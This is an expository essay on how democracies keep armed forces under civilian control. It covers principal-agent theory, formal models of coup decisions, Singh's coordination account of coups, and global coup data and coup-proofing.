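# Civilian Control of the Military: How Democracies Keep Armed Forces Answerable to Elected Authority

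## What civilian control of the military means and how it can fail

Civilian control of the military means that elected leaders, and officials answerable to them, decide what the armed forces do. Their decisions include whether to go to war, how many soldiers to recruit and which officers to promote. In *The Civil-military Problematique*, the political scientist Peter Feaver (1996) gave the standard statement of the problem, which is that a state needs a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask but subordinate enough to do only what they authorise.

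An army's weapons, discipline and habit of moving together on one order make it useful against an invader, but they would serve it just as well against its own government. This makes it hard for a state to have an army that is both strong and safe. A state could remove the danger by keeping no army, and a few do. Most governments judge that they need one, so they try to manage the danger.

### From voters to soldiers

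Democracies maintain civilian control of the military through delegation. Voters choose a legislature and, directly or through that legislature, a chief executive. The legislature passes laws and approves funding. The executive directs a defence ministry, and the minister gives orders to senior commanders, who pass them down the ranks to soldiers. Air University's *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* describes this as nested delegation, in which the public delegates governing to the government, and the government delegates the use of force to the military.

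In principle, military officers have no authority of their own. The historian Richard Kohn, in *An Essay on Civilian Control of the Military* (1997), applies this to every decision, including the punishment of a sentry who falls asleep on duty. In his account, officers decide only what civilians have left to them, out of convenience or tradition or because officers do it better.

The United States deliberately divides control of the military between the president and Congress. Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, attributes this to the framers' fear of a powerful military. They made the president commander in chief but gave Congress the power to declare war, to raise and support forces and to write the rules that govern them. The law also requires the secretary of defense to be "appointed from civilian life". When Donald Trump chose the retired Marine general James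 Mattis for the post in 2016, the law required seven years out of uniform. Mattis had not been out that long, so he needed an exception from Congress. According to Friend, in *Mightier Than the Sword*, no president had asked for one in more than six decades.

Officers and civilians still argue over who may direct whom. In a 2021 article that the National Defense University reprints for senior officers, Feaver and Kohn point out that only the president and the secretary of defense may properly give the military orders, though the two can assign other civilians to oversee it and ask for information. They write that officers who resent such oversight may think or say, "I believe in civilian control, but you are the wrong civilian."

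Social scientists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. A defence minister is the president's agent and the generals' principal. The agent has its own interests and usually knows more than the principal. Generals know more than ministers partly because officers spend decades learning a trade that few ministers have practised, and partly because the military produces much of the evidence ministers rely on. Suppose a president asks how many troops it would take to hold a city for a year, and the generals answer 40,000. That may be their honest estimate, or they may dislike the mission and have chosen a figure high enough to get it cancelled. The president cannot tell which from the number alone, and most of the people able to check it are also in the military. Feaver built a theory of monitoring and punishment on this gap in knowledge.

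### Civilian control and democratic control

Kohn observes that civilian control is necessary for democracy but can also exist without it. A dictator who has never served in the military, and whose generals carry out his every order, has civilian control in the literal sense. Mao Zedong wanted something close to this when he wrote in 1938 that the Communist Party must command the gun and never the reverse.

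Democratic control is narrower than civilian control. It requires that voters choose the civilians in charge and can remove them, and that the law bind those civilians as well as the officers. Kohn adds that the military has to answer to the whole structure of government, including the legislature that examines its budget and the courts that hold individual soldiers to account. If an elected president shuts the legislature out of military affairs and the army stays loyal to him, the country still has civilian control but has lost much of its democratic control. Writers on democracies usually mean democratic control when they say "civilian control."

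Democratic control requires officers to defer to civilians who know less about war than they do. Feaver, as quoted by Air University, writes that less expert civilians "are still rightfully in charge", and he calls this principle a right to be wrong. In an article reprinted by the National Defense University, Feaver and Kohn base it on the electorate, the "ultimate principal". Politicians have authority because voters elect them and can remove them, not because they are wiser than officers. If generals could set aside an order because it was foolish, the voters' choice would count only where the generals agreed with it.

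Military expertise also covers only part of any decision to fight. Officers can estimate how many lives and ships an operation would lose, but their judgement carries no special weight on whether the aim justifies those losses, given everything else the country wants.

Officers can still speak up under civilian control. Feaver and Kohn hold that officers have a duty to present options that politicians will dislike. Civilians also have a right to hear workable versions of the course they prefer, even when the military is sure it is a mistake.

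In January 2007 George W. Bush ordered a surge of additional troops to Iraq, although key commanders had recommended against it. In *The Right to Be Right* (2011), Feaver, who had worked on Bush's National Security Council staff, reconstructed the decision from published accounts and interviews. He concluded that a president who deferred to his commanders would never have ordered the surge, while one who simply overrode them might have faced a revolt of the generals and a collapse of political support at home. Bush mixed the two approaches, which Feaver thinks worked better than either would have alone. That is a former insider's judgement about alternatives that were never tried, so it deserves some caution. It suggests that even a president with the full right to be wrong may have to bargain to use it.

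Feaver wrote in *Right or Wrong?* (2025), a retrospective for the fiftieth anniversary of *Armed Forces & Society*, which had published the 1996 article, that his account had been right enough in theory but perhaps not in practice. Thirty years of American experience had shown him how much depends on norms and how much civilians' right to be wrong strains officers' professionalism. He now wants scholars to study the norms that build everyday trust between civilians and the military.

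### How control fails

The most familiar failure is a military coup. In September 1973 the Chilean armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende, and General Augusto Pinochet ruled until 1990. Military regimes were once common. Kohn estimates that they governed seventy or more countries in the late 1980s.

Soldiers can also evade a government's policy without overthrowing it. In 1951 General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the forces fighting in Korea, repeatedly attacked President Harry Truman's policy of limiting the war in public, until Truman dismissed him. Most evasion is quieter. Officers can delay carrying out a policy, or omit from a briefing the option they don't want to carry out. Feaver and Kohn single out the phrase "best military advice", which recent chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officers, have used for their recommendations to a president.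 To a civilian the phrase can sound like a threat, because "best" allows only one recommendation, and a president who rejects it may have to defend himself if it leaks.

Civilian control can also fail when an elected leader turns the army against the constitution. In April 1992 Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, closed the country's Congress with the army's support. Political scientists call this a self-coup, an attempt by a leader already in office to take unlawful powers, often with military help. The Peruvian army made Fujimori's self-coup possible by obeying him.

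Feaver's 1996 statement does not cover this case, since it requires only that the military do what civilians authorise. *A Politically Neutral Military Is Not Always Obedient*, a 2025 Lawfare essay, criticises this omission. The scholar who wrote it, who had just resigned from West Point, the US Army's academy, argues that even a dictator wants an army that can fight and will not turn on its master. Plato, who opposed democracy, wanted soldiers to be like loyal dogs. Citizens of a democracy also need protection from leaders who would use the army against them, which is easier to do the more completely officers obey.

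If that is right, strict obedience guards against coups and evasion but makes misuse easier. The scholar would instead let officers resist lawful orders in extraordinary cases, where an order clearly threatens civil society, by methods that include going to the public and "slow rolling" the order. But an officer who merely dislikes a policy can use the same methods, and a minister would struggle to tell the two kinds of resistance apart. The Lawfare essay concedes part of this problem when it says that officers who set themselves up as independent constitutional courts would end the constitutional order. Feaver and other critics hold that the duty to obey lawful orders has no exceptions.

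Other remedies have similar drawbacks. Samuel Huntington, whose 1957 book *The Soldier and the State* founded the modern debate, proposed keeping officers out of politics by giving them independence within their profession. Kohn calls the result a paradox, because the more autonomy the military has, the less control civilians exercise over it. Splitting authority between a president and a legislature makes it harder for one leader to misuse the army, but it also lets officers play one set of civilians off against the other. Shrinking the army makes it less of a threat to its own government, but also less of a threat to the country's enemies.

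Civilian control of the military can coexist with threats to democracy, as Brooks's account of recent American events illustrates. She lists the senior officers whom Trump removed in 2025, beginning with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and describes their replacements as people the president considered more loyal to his agenda. That June the administration sent National Guard troops and Marines to Los Angeles in support of its immigration policy, a deployment whose legality was in dispute when she wrote. She concludes that civilians "are most assuredly controlling the military", and in the same essay she describes the country as facing unprecedented authoritarian threats. Readers may dispute the second judgement, but it is consistent with the first, and anyone who watches only for disobedient generals will miss the possibility that both are true.

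### Degrees of control

Few countries have either complete civilian control or none. Kohn places them along a continuum, from states under military rule to states with no standing forces, and proposes judging each by the relative influence of officers and civilians over decisions on war, defence and internal security. The balance can also differ between policy areas within a country. Elected civilians may set every tax, for example, while the military keeps control of arms purchases or the policing of a border province. A policy area, budget or set of offices that remains outside elected control in this way is called a reserved domain. The boundary between civilian and military authority is especially loose in the conduct of operations. Feaver and Kohn say that it lies wherever civilian leaders put it at a given moment, and that it shifts with the political stakes, the president's interests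 and changes in technology.

Coup counts are an easy but poor measure of civilian control. Democracies have few coups, and *Erosion of Civilian Control in Democracies* points out that researchers still do not know whether the conditions that lead to coups in autocracies also weaken civilian control in democracies in less dramatic ways. Counting acts of disobedience is not much better. An army may obey because it accepts civilian authority, because it already wanted to do what it was told, or because the minister found out beforehand what the generals would tolerate and ordered only that. Sharan Grewal, who reviewed *Routes to Reform* in 2024, says the test is whether the military obeys orders it does not otherwise want to obey. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a military meets this test without studying the country closely.

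For their 2023 book, David Kuehn and Aurel Croissant closely studied 66 democracies of the "third wave", the run of transitions from authoritarian rule that began in the mid-1970s. Their data cover 1974 to 2010, and they assess civilian control separately in five areas.

| Area | What the measure covers |
|---|---|
| Elite recruitment | Whether officers hold political office or control who does |
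| Public policy | Military influence over policy outside security and defence |
| Internal security | Military involvement in, and control over, security operations at home |
| National defence | Whether civilians devise and decide defence policy |
| Military organisation | Whether civilians decide doctrine, education, procurement and promotions |

The new democracies did well on elite recruitment and public policy. They made slower progress, and sometimes none, on internal security, defence and military organisation, the areas closest to what officers regard as their profession. A single score would have hidden this difference. Grewal cautions that the sample leaves out democracies that lasted only a year or two and, since coups tend to come early, may therefore exclude some of the countries with the most dangerous armies.

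The data also bear on the worry that obedience makes misuse easier. Kuehn and Croissant examined all 18 democratic breakdowns in their set and, where an elected leader dismantled democracy, asked whether the army had joined in or stood by. The armies that joined in tended to be under higher civilian control than those that stood by, and were more likely to have a role in internal security. Because some of the 18 breakdowns were coups, this comparison rests on even fewer cases, and *Routes to Reform* cannot establish that control caused the complicity. Still, the pattern fits the West Point scholar's argument.

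## Why armies seize power: models of the coup decision

Officers considering a coup weigh the chance to govern the country against the risk of prison or death. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of this choice, mostly with dictators in mind. The models leave out nearly everything about real armies, but they help researchers check whether an argument about coups is logically consistent.

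The usual argument is the guardianship dilemma, the problem that an army able to protect the state is also able to overthrow its government. The traditional version holds that a government facing a more dangerous enemy has more to fear from its own army, because the extra soldiers, better weapons and more capable commanders it needs for war would also help a coup succeed.

*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) argues that this reasoning is incomplete because officers who overthrow a government inherit its enemies. When Malian soldiers removed President Amadou Toumani Touré in March 2012, they still had a Tuareg rebellion to fight. Officers who expect to lose the country to an invader or a rebel army have less reason to seize power.

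### The coup as a gamble

Suppose an army's leaders get benefits worth 4 if they stay loyal, 10 if they rule the country themselves, and nothing if they try a coup and fail. If coups succeed half the time and the country has no outside enemy, attempting a coup is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average. That is more than the 4 they get by staying loyal, so leaders who care only about these benefits will attempt one.

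The calculation changes if an enemy may destroy the state. The state survives with probability 0.8 if the army stays loyal, but only 0.5 after a coup, perhaps because the coup has split the army. Loyalty is now worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The leaders benefit from a coup only if it succeeds and the state then survives, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5. The threat lowers the value of both choices, but it lowers the value of a coup more, so the same leaders now stay loyal.

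McMahon and Slantchev's model has two players, a ruler and a general. The ruler first chooses the general's competence and the social group he comes from, and decides how many military resources to give him, paying for each unit. The general then stays loyal or attempts a coup. Finally, whoever is in charge has to fight a threat from outside the government, which may be a foreign army or a rebellion at home.

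A ruler who survives gets 1, minus what she spent on the army. A loyal general gets a benefit *b*, somewhere between 0 and 1, if the state defeats the threat. It is higher for generals from groups that do well under the regime. A general who takes over gets 1 if he then defeats the threat, but he pays a cost *c* for attempting a coup, whether or not it works. Anyone who loses a fight gets 0. The general's chance of winning one is

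θ*m* / (θ*m* + opponent's resources)

where *m* is the resources he has and θ is his competence. The ruler's own guards count as 1 and the outside threat as *T*. It follows that the general attempts a coup only when

(chance of beating the threat) × (chance the coup succeeds − *b*) > *c*.

A larger threat reduces what a general can hope to gain from a coup but not what the general stands to lose by attempting one, so a large enough threat will keep any general loyal.

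Unlike the published model, the illustration makes loyalty the better choice by assuming that a coup weakens the state. In the model, the general fights the same enemy with the same resources whether he is loyal or has just taken over, so his chance of beating it does not change. With a survival probability of 0.8 in both cases, the illustrative coup would be worth 4, more than loyalty at 3.2. Loyalty can be worth more only if attempting a coup itself reduces the general's payoff. If the attempt subtracts 0.5, and the enemy is so strong that the state survives just 40 per cent of the time either way, loyalty is worth 1.6 and a coup 1.5. The illustration also fixes the coup's chance of success at one half, while in the model it rises with the resources the ruler hands over. It also leaves out the ruler, who in the model anticipates the danger and plans around it.

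In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler who knows the size of the threat can always avoid a coup. She works out the largest army with which the general will stay loyal. If that is enough for the war, she pays for the army she needs. If it isn't, she keeps the army smaller than she needs and accepts a higher risk of losing to the enemy. This result left McMahon and Slantchev with a puzzle, since real armies do attempt coups.

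### When the army knows more than the ruler

They answer that generals often know more about the enemy than rulers do. In their revised model, only the general sees whether the threat is small or large, so the ruler has to choose an army based on her best guess.

McMahon and Slantchev draw their graphs for a general 16 times as competent as the ruler, with *b* at 0.25, *c* at 0.30, a small threat of 1 and a large threat of 4. These values are illustrative and were not estimated from any real army. With them, the formulas give the results below. The smaller army is the largest that stays loyal when the threat is small, and the larger army is the best one for fighting the large threat.

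| Army the ruler pays for | Actual threat | What the general does | Ruler's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (0.14 units) | Small | Stays loyal | 0.69 |
| Smaller (0.14 units) | Large | Stays loyal | 0.35 |
| Larger (0.25 units) | Large | Stays loyal | 0.50 |
| Larger (0.25 units) | Small | Attempts a coup | 0.04 |

The ruler does so badly in the last row because the coup fails only one time in five, and even when it fails she has to face the enemy without her general. With these values, she should pay for the larger army only if she is about 96 per cent sure that the threat is large. In the published solution, a ruler who takes that risk still trims the army slightly in case she is wrong.

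On this account a serious enemy does not cause coups. They happen when the ruler overestimates the enemy and the general knows better.

In *Appendix C* to the article, McMahon and Slantchev explain why asking the general how bad the threat is may not help the ruler. Armies want money and independence, and an honest report of a modest threat could lead the ruler to cut both. Knowing this, she may doubt the army's reports even when they are accurate. Many rulers set up separate intelligence services for this reason. The appendix adds that victory can be dangerous, because once the army has defeated the enemy, nothing outside the country deters it from seizing power. A nervous ruler may therefore prefer to keep a rivalry going.

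McMahon and Slantchev also conclude that a ruler should always choose the most competent general available and control him through the resources he is given. This contradicts a common view that dictators prefer loyal mediocrities. They tested their conclusion on Iraq's high command after the war with Iran, when Saddam Hussein needed good generals less urgently. Of the 27 commanders who served in 1987 or 1988, 19 kept their posts or won promotion over roughly the next two years. Two had died, two had retired, and the fate of the other four is unknown. This is evidence against a wholesale purge of able officers after the war, but it covers only a small group in one country, and McMahon and Slantchev call it only suggestive. Hussein had also begun the war with party loyalists in command, many of whom turned out to be incompetent. McMahon and Slantchev reply that he had mistaken party membership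 for skill. Their model excludes such mistakes because it assumes the ruler can always see how competent a general is.

### Pay and promises

A government could also try to buy loyalty. In *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, Besley and Robinson (2010) study how governments decide what kind of army to build when they know that a strong one may later stage a coup. According to McMahon and Slantchev's summary, high pay can keep an army of the ideal size loyal, but only if soldiers believe it will continue. If groups in society fight hard enough over public spending, the government cannot credibly promise this and settles for a smaller, weaker army.

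In both models, therefore, the government deliberately limits its army, but for different reasons. Besley and Robinson's government does so because soldiers do not trust its promises. McMahon and Slantchev's ruler hands over the resources before the general decides, so trust is not an issue, yet she still limits what she gives. McMahon and Slantchev object that Besley and Robinson cannot explain why coups occur, because none occurs in their model. McMahon and Slantchev's own model also produces no coups until they assume that the ruler does not know the size of the threat.

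In *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010) attribute coups, mainly against new democracies, to promises that soldiers cannot trust. In their model, a rich elite builds an army to hold down the poor majority. If repression fails and democracy arrives, the new government inherits soldiers it has no use for. It can pay them well now, but they don't believe its promises about later years because they know it will disband them as soon as it can.

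The payment now therefore has to make up for everything that soldiers would gain from permanent military rule. Suppose, as another illustration, that a soldier would get 10 a year under a military government and 4 a year as a civilian in a democracy, and that he values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's. If a coup succeeds half the time, Acemoglu and colleagues' formula sets the payment that prevents it at

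(0.9 / 0.1) × 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 27.

The government cannot raise that much. A military government would tax the country to the limit and give all the revenue to the soldiers, so 10 each is the most that anyone can pay them. With these numbers, the new democracy can buy off its army only if a coup has less than about a 19 per cent chance of success. Greater inequality makes the army harder to buy off, because civilian life in a democracy then offers a soldier less. Oil and minerals have the same effect, because they add to what a military government could take.

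A foreign enemy helps here too, though for a different reason. A democracy that needs its army for defence doesn't want to disband it, so soldiers can expect their pay to continue. If the enemy has only a 10 per cent chance of disappearing each year, the democracy in the illustration can buy off an army whose coup would have up to about a 35 per cent chance of success.

McMahon and Slantchev doubt that the problem of promises is this severe. They point out that no government can disband an army overnight, and that the threat of a coup gives the government every reason to keep paying for as long as the army exists. In Acemoglu and colleagues' own formula, a government that takes longer to disband its army can buy off a more dangerous one, which partly supports this objection. The model is therefore most convincing for countries where a new government could dismiss its soldiers quickly and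 would want to.

Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, propose that regimes founded by rebels tend to last so long because their leaders can make promises that their commanders believe. A rebel leader has to give his commanders real authority to win battles, and after years of fighting together they have grounds to trust the bargain he offers once in power. An elected government that inherits its predecessor's army has no such history with its generals.

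### Letting the government fall

In all of these models, a disloyal army tries to take power from the ruler. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds that such an army can also do nothing when a crowd or a rebel force tries to overthrow the ruler.

Suppose the danger in the first illustration is instead a popular uprising, which the regime survives with probability 0.8 if the army fights for it. Loyalty is still worth 3.2 and a coup 2.5. If the protesters would keep the army on after winning, on terms worth 3.5 to its leaders, those leaders do best to stay in barracks. If the protesters plan to abolish the army and put its generals on trial, standing aside is worth nothing and the army fights for the regime.

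Paine argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because those armies have little reason to risk themselves for the current government. A capable army often survives a change of regime intact, since the next government needs it too. It has a strong motive to defend the ruler only when a radical movement threatens everyone at the top, including the generals.

Egypt's President Hosni Mubarak tried to keep his army loyal by giving it privileges. According to *Appendix C*, officers enjoyed economic opportunities that civilians lacked, and the army ran businesses for profit, including one that made Jeeps. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, such benefits make a general less likely to rebel. But when mass protests broke out in 2011, the army did not use force to save Mubarak, and it kept its businesses after he fell. If officers expect to keep their privileges under the next government, those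 privileges give them little reason to defend the current one.

### Foreign enemies and enemies at home

Michael Desch linked threats to loyalty in *Civilian Control of the Military* (1999), sixteen years before McMahon and Slantchev. He argued that foreign threats strengthen civilian control and internal threats weaken it. A foreign enemy turns officers' attention outward, unites civilian politicians and tends to put people who understand defence into office. An enemy at home divides the politicians and gives the army political work to do. *Agency Theory*, an article assessing Feaver's work, omits this distinction when it summarises Desch's thesis as the claim that civilian control is weakest when the threat is lowest.

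Several of Desch's cases fit his theory well. American civilians, in his judgement, got their way with the military more often during the Cold War than just after it. In Argentina, Brazil and Chile, armies that saw left-wing movements at home as their main enemy seized power in the 1960s and 1970s. Germany is harder to explain, because it was fighting for its survival in the First World War when Generals Hindenburg and Ludendorff came to dominate its civilian government. Desch held that Germany, like Japan between the wars and France during the Algerian war, faced both foreign and internal threats, and that the outcome in such cases depended more on the military's own doctrine. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any outcome is compatible with a mixed threat.

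Pakistan is a more serious problem for Desch's claim. It has faced a much larger rival in India since independence, yet its generals seized power in 1958, 1977 and 1999. India faced Pakistan, China and several insurgencies, and has never had a military government. Paul Staniland, who compared the two countries in 2008, concluded that the effect of a threat depends on whether people regard the regime as legitimate and whether its institutions are strong. Syria also fits the claim badly. McMahon and Slantchev count eight successful coups there between 1950 and 1970, while relations with Israel stayed tense throughout. The other half of Desch's claim also has exceptions. Colombia's elected governments fought guerrillas for decades after 1958 without losing power to the army, although the army gained wide freedom in how it fought them.

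Statistical work gives Desch some support. As McMahon and Slantchev report, Piplani and Talmadge (2015) found coups less likely when a country was at war, and Arbatli and Arbatli (2014) found them less likely even during international crises. McMahon and Slantchev think their model can explain both findings, because a ruler and his generals have little room to disagree about how dangerous the enemy is during a war, but their estimates can diverge in a long peace. Arbatli and Arbatli suggest instead that crises rally the public and make promises to the military more credible, and Piplani and Talmadge suggest that officers at war have fewer chances to plot and cannot tell who would join them. The findings fit all of these explanations, so they cannot show which one is right.

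The cases suggest that a foreign enemy makes a coup less attractive, but not enough to protect a government that its own officers regard as illegitimate. There is less reason to treat internal threats separately than Desch supposed. An uprising may give the army an opportunity to seize power, as in Chile, or frighten the generals into loyalty, as Paine argues. The generals' choice seems to depend more on what the rebels would do to the army than on which side of the border they come from.

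### Getting other officers to join

In the formal models, one general decides for the whole army, but real plotters command at most part of it and have to win over the rest or keep it from intervening. Naunihal Singh built his theory on this problem in *Seizing Power* (2014).

When a battalion commander near the capital hears that another unit has arrested the president, he has to guess whether the other battalions will join the coup or resist it. Taking the opposite side from them could get him killed or jailed, and he doesn't want his men to fight fellow soldiers. The other commanders are also trying to guess what he will do. Because each decision depends on what the others are expected to do, his opinion of the president may hardly matter.

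Singh treats a coup as what game theorists call a coordination game, in which each player does best by matching what the others do. In his account, the winner is whoever convinces the rest of the army that the result is already settled, so plotters rush to the radio station to announce that they are in control, often long before they are. He contrasts this with two common views of a coup, as a battle that the stronger side wins and as a kind of election that the more popular side wins.

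Singh drew on about 300 hours of interviews with coup participants, many of them in Ghana, and on a dataset of 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000. Coups led by the most senior officers succeeded most often, and those led by ordinary soldiers least often. This fits his theory, because a chief of staff can call commanders to a meeting and tell them what is happening, while a corporal has to capture a transmitter to reach them. It also fits the view of a coup as a battle, since generals usually command more troops.

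The two are easier to tell apart in individual cases. In June 1979 mutinous soldiers in Ghana freed Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings, who was on trial for an earlier coup attempt, and put him on the radio. The government fell, although he held no senior command. In August 1991 the plotters in Moscow included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, so they had far more force than their opponents. But they failed to silence Boris Yeltsin, who defied them from the top of a tank, and commanders hesitated until the coup collapsed.

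The evidence is limited because people who describe a coup years later may remember their choices as more calculated than they were. Singh's data also cover only attempted coups, and his theory better explains why attempts succeed than why officers begin them. The two questions are related, though, because officers who doubt that others will follow may never start.

Singh's theory also casts doubt on the assumption in McMahon and Slantchev's model that extra resources always make a coup more likely to succeed. They concede that beyond some size an army may become too complex for any general to organise a coup, and suggest this may explain the political quiet of the Soviet, Chinese and North Korean armies, but they expect such cases to be rare. If Singh is right, the need to get other commanders to join restrains smaller armies too, at least while plotters depend on human officers rather than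 AI-controlled forces.

### From dictatorships to democracies

Singh's account applies to democracies with little change, since officers who move against an elected government must also guess what the rest of the military will do. In April 1961 four French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle went on television and radio in uniform, as plotters usually try to do themselves, and ordered soldiers not to obey the generals. Conscripts in Algeria heard him on transistor radios, many units refused to join the revolt, and it collapsed within days.

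Acemoglu and colleagues' argument applies directly to new democracies, especially those that inherit an army built for repression. It applies less to older democracies, where soldiers can expect the army to still exist in twenty years no matter who wins the next election.

The ruler's methods in McMahon and Slantchev's model apply poorly to democracies. A dictator can pick generals from a favoured ethnic group and set the army's budget alone, but in most democracies the law forbids such favouritism and the legislature shares control of the budget. McMahon and Slantchev's point about information still applies, because officers who want a larger budget have the same reason to exaggerate a threat. In an established democracy, however, the usual result is a distorted defence policy rather than a coup.

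Paine's argument needs a different moral judgement in a democracy. An army that lets a mob overthrow an elected government has failed in its duty. But an army that refuses to shoot peaceful protesters for a president who has lost an election may be protecting the constitution, even if the president calls it disloyal. The only outcome recorded in the models is whether the army saved the ruler, so both cases are counted the same way.

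The models also assume that the general would take power if he expected to gain enough from it. McMahon and Slantchev make this a condition, *b* + *c* < 1, under which a general certain of success would always prefer a coup to loyalty. If the condition fails, the general stays loyal however many weapons the ruler gives him, and the guardianship dilemma disappears. That is roughly the position of the strongest democracies, which keep very powerful armies without fearing them. The models can describe this by setting the general's losses from a coup very high, but they do not explain how those losses became so high, or whether officers in such countries make this calculation at all.

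## Why civilian control has been hard to establish in many states

About half of the world's countries have had a coup or attempted coup since 1950, according to the International Monetary Fund working paper *Political Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2024). Four in five of those countries have had more than one. Their elected governments often have to control officers who have seen a coup succeed or taken part in one.

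### The record since 1950

The IMF's figures come from a dataset that the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne maintain. Their 2011 paper, *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting chief executive. An attempt counts as successful if its leaders hold power for at least seven days. The August 1991 attempt in the Soviet Union counts as a failure because its leaders lasted only three days.

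Powell and Thyne leave plots and rumours out of their data, partly because governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. They also leave out self-coups, such as Fujimori's closure of the Peruvian Congress and the South Korean president's declaration of martial law in December 2024.

Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. Africa had 169 of the attempts, the Americas 145 and Europe only 12. Cebotari and colleagues report that by September 2023 the total had reached 491 in 97 countries, and almost exactly half had succeeded. Attempts averaged 12 a year in the 1960s and 3 a year in the 2010s. From the start of 2020 to September 2023 there were 15, all but one in sub-Saharan Africa. That is about four a year, more than in the 2010s but only a third of the rate in the 1960s.

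Modern Ghana's *Africa coups* (2025) lists ten successful coups in Africa between August 2020 and November 2025: two each in Mali and Burkina Faso, and one each in Guinea, Sudan, Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau. The list omits Chad, where generals installed the dead president's son in April 2021, but the IMF paper includes Chad in the wave of coups. Two later attempts failed. In December 2025 soldiers in Benin announced on television that they had ousted President Patrice Talon, but loyal troops held out. Vanguard's *Benin hunts soldiers behind failed coup* (2025) reports that neighbouring Nigeria launched strikes to help the loyal troops. In August 2026 mutinous soldiers in Niger's capital fought for several hours against the junta that had taken power there in 2023.

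On the dataset's website, Powell and Thyne have provisionally added the attempt in Niger and warned of substantial revisions to come. They give no running total, but Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau, Benin and Niger would bring the count to at least 495 before those revisions. Other definitions give very different totals. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026, including 281 conspiracies that never became attempts.

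Soldiers who take power also tend to stay longer than they promise. Guinea-Bissau's junta announced a one-year transition in November 2025. On the first anniversary of the coup, it postponed elections for another two years, as allAfrica's *Guinea-Bissau Junta Delays Presidential Vote for 2 Years* (2026) reports. Cebotari and colleagues find that low-income countries take four years on average to hold an election after a coup, compared with two years in high-income countries.

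### Poverty and the coup trap

Poor countries have more coups than rich ones. Londregan and Poole (1990), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, established this with data on 121 countries between 1950 and 1982. Cebotari and colleagues put the probability of at least one coup at 28 per cent for countries in the poorest fifth by income and less than 5 per cent for the richest fifth.

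A recent coup also makes another more likely, a pattern that Collier and Hoeffler (2005), who studied Africa, call a trap. In the IMF model, the risk drops substantially only after about 23 years without a coup. In Singh's theory, one reason for the pattern is that commanders who have seen a coup succeed more readily believe that the next one will.

Poverty may be partly a result of coups. Aya and Tucker (2026), in the IMF paper *Political Fragility*, estimate that a coup lowers economic growth by about 2.3 percentage points in the same year and by about five points in total over the next five years. But this cannot explain the whole link between poverty and coups, because growth is already weak beforehand. In their data, countries that had coups grew by 2.7 per cent in the year before one, compared with 4 per cent in ordinary years. A political crisis might cause both the slow growth and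 the coup, so this pattern does not prove that hardship leads officers to act.

Researchers agree less about whether grievances make coups more likely. Collier and Hoeffler found that neither inequality nor political repression significantly raised the risk of a coup in Africa. Cebotari and colleagues found that high inequality helped predict coups worldwide between 2000 and 2019, but they warn that their model identifies conditions that precede coups without showing which ones cause them.

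The model forecast coups well. Cebotari and colleagues fitted it to data from 1970 to 2019, then used it to identify the countries most at risk over the next three years. Its top 25 included every country that went on to have a coup except Myanmar, nine of the ten in total.

### Coup-proofing and its price

A ruler can reorganise an army faster than he can make a country rich. Coup-proofing means taking measures that make a coup harder. James Quinlivan gave the best-known account in a 1999 article on Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria.

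Rulers there gave the posts that a coup would depend on, such as command of the tanks nearest the capital, to people from communities with a stake in the regime. Saddam Hussein relied on relatives and men from the area around Tikrit, his home town, and Syria's Hafez al-Assad relied on fellow members of the Alawite minority. Rulers also built parallel forces outside the regular army, such as the Saudi National Guard. To stop a coup, such a force only has to hold the capital long enough for other commanders to doubt that the coup will succeed, even if it couldn't defeat the whole army. Rulers also had several security agencies with overlapping duties watch the army and one another, so that no single security chief could safely hide a plot or lead one.

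In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), Erica De Bruin used data on security forces in 110 countries to test whether rival forces protect governments from coups. Coup attempts were more likely to fail where such forces existed, but they were no less frequent. Creating a new force raised the risk of an attempt in the following year, which De Bruin attributes to resentment among regular officers.

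A presidential guard strong enough to stop a coup can also carry one out. In July 2023 Niger's presidential guard detained the elected president it was supposed to protect, and its commander, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, took his place. Three years later the same guard saved Tchiani from a mutiny. *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) quotes a diplomatic source as saying that the guard recaptured an air base from the mutineers with Russian help.

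Coup-proofing also makes armies worse at fighting. Officers promoted for loyalty may be incompetent, and units that the ruler forbids to train together cannot coordinate in battle. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) examines these effects in Iraq's war with Iran. For years Saddam restricted training, kept decisions in Baghdad and promoted by loyalty, and his army did badly despite being larger and better equipped. After serious defeats in 1986 he relaxed these practices in part of the army, chiefly the Republican Guard, which helped retake the Faw peninsula in less than two days in April 1988. Iraq's chemical weapons and Iran's exhaustion also contributed to that victory. Talmadge has stronger evidence from comparing units within the same army, which had similar weapons but fought differently depending on how tightly the regime controlled them.

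Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt found that in wars between states from 1967 to 1999, countries that divided their own ground forces into more rival organizations lost more soldiers relative to their enemies. Some of these armies may have been weak to begin with, since insecure rulers are the most likely to organize their forces to prevent coups.

Elected leaders use these methods too. Nouri al-Maliki, Iraq's prime minister from 2006 to 2014, gave orders to commanders through his own office and filled senior posts with loyalists. In June 2014 the divisions defending Mosul collapsed when a much smaller force of Islamic State fighters attacked. Corruption and desertion had also weakened those divisions, so his appointments explain only part of the defeat.

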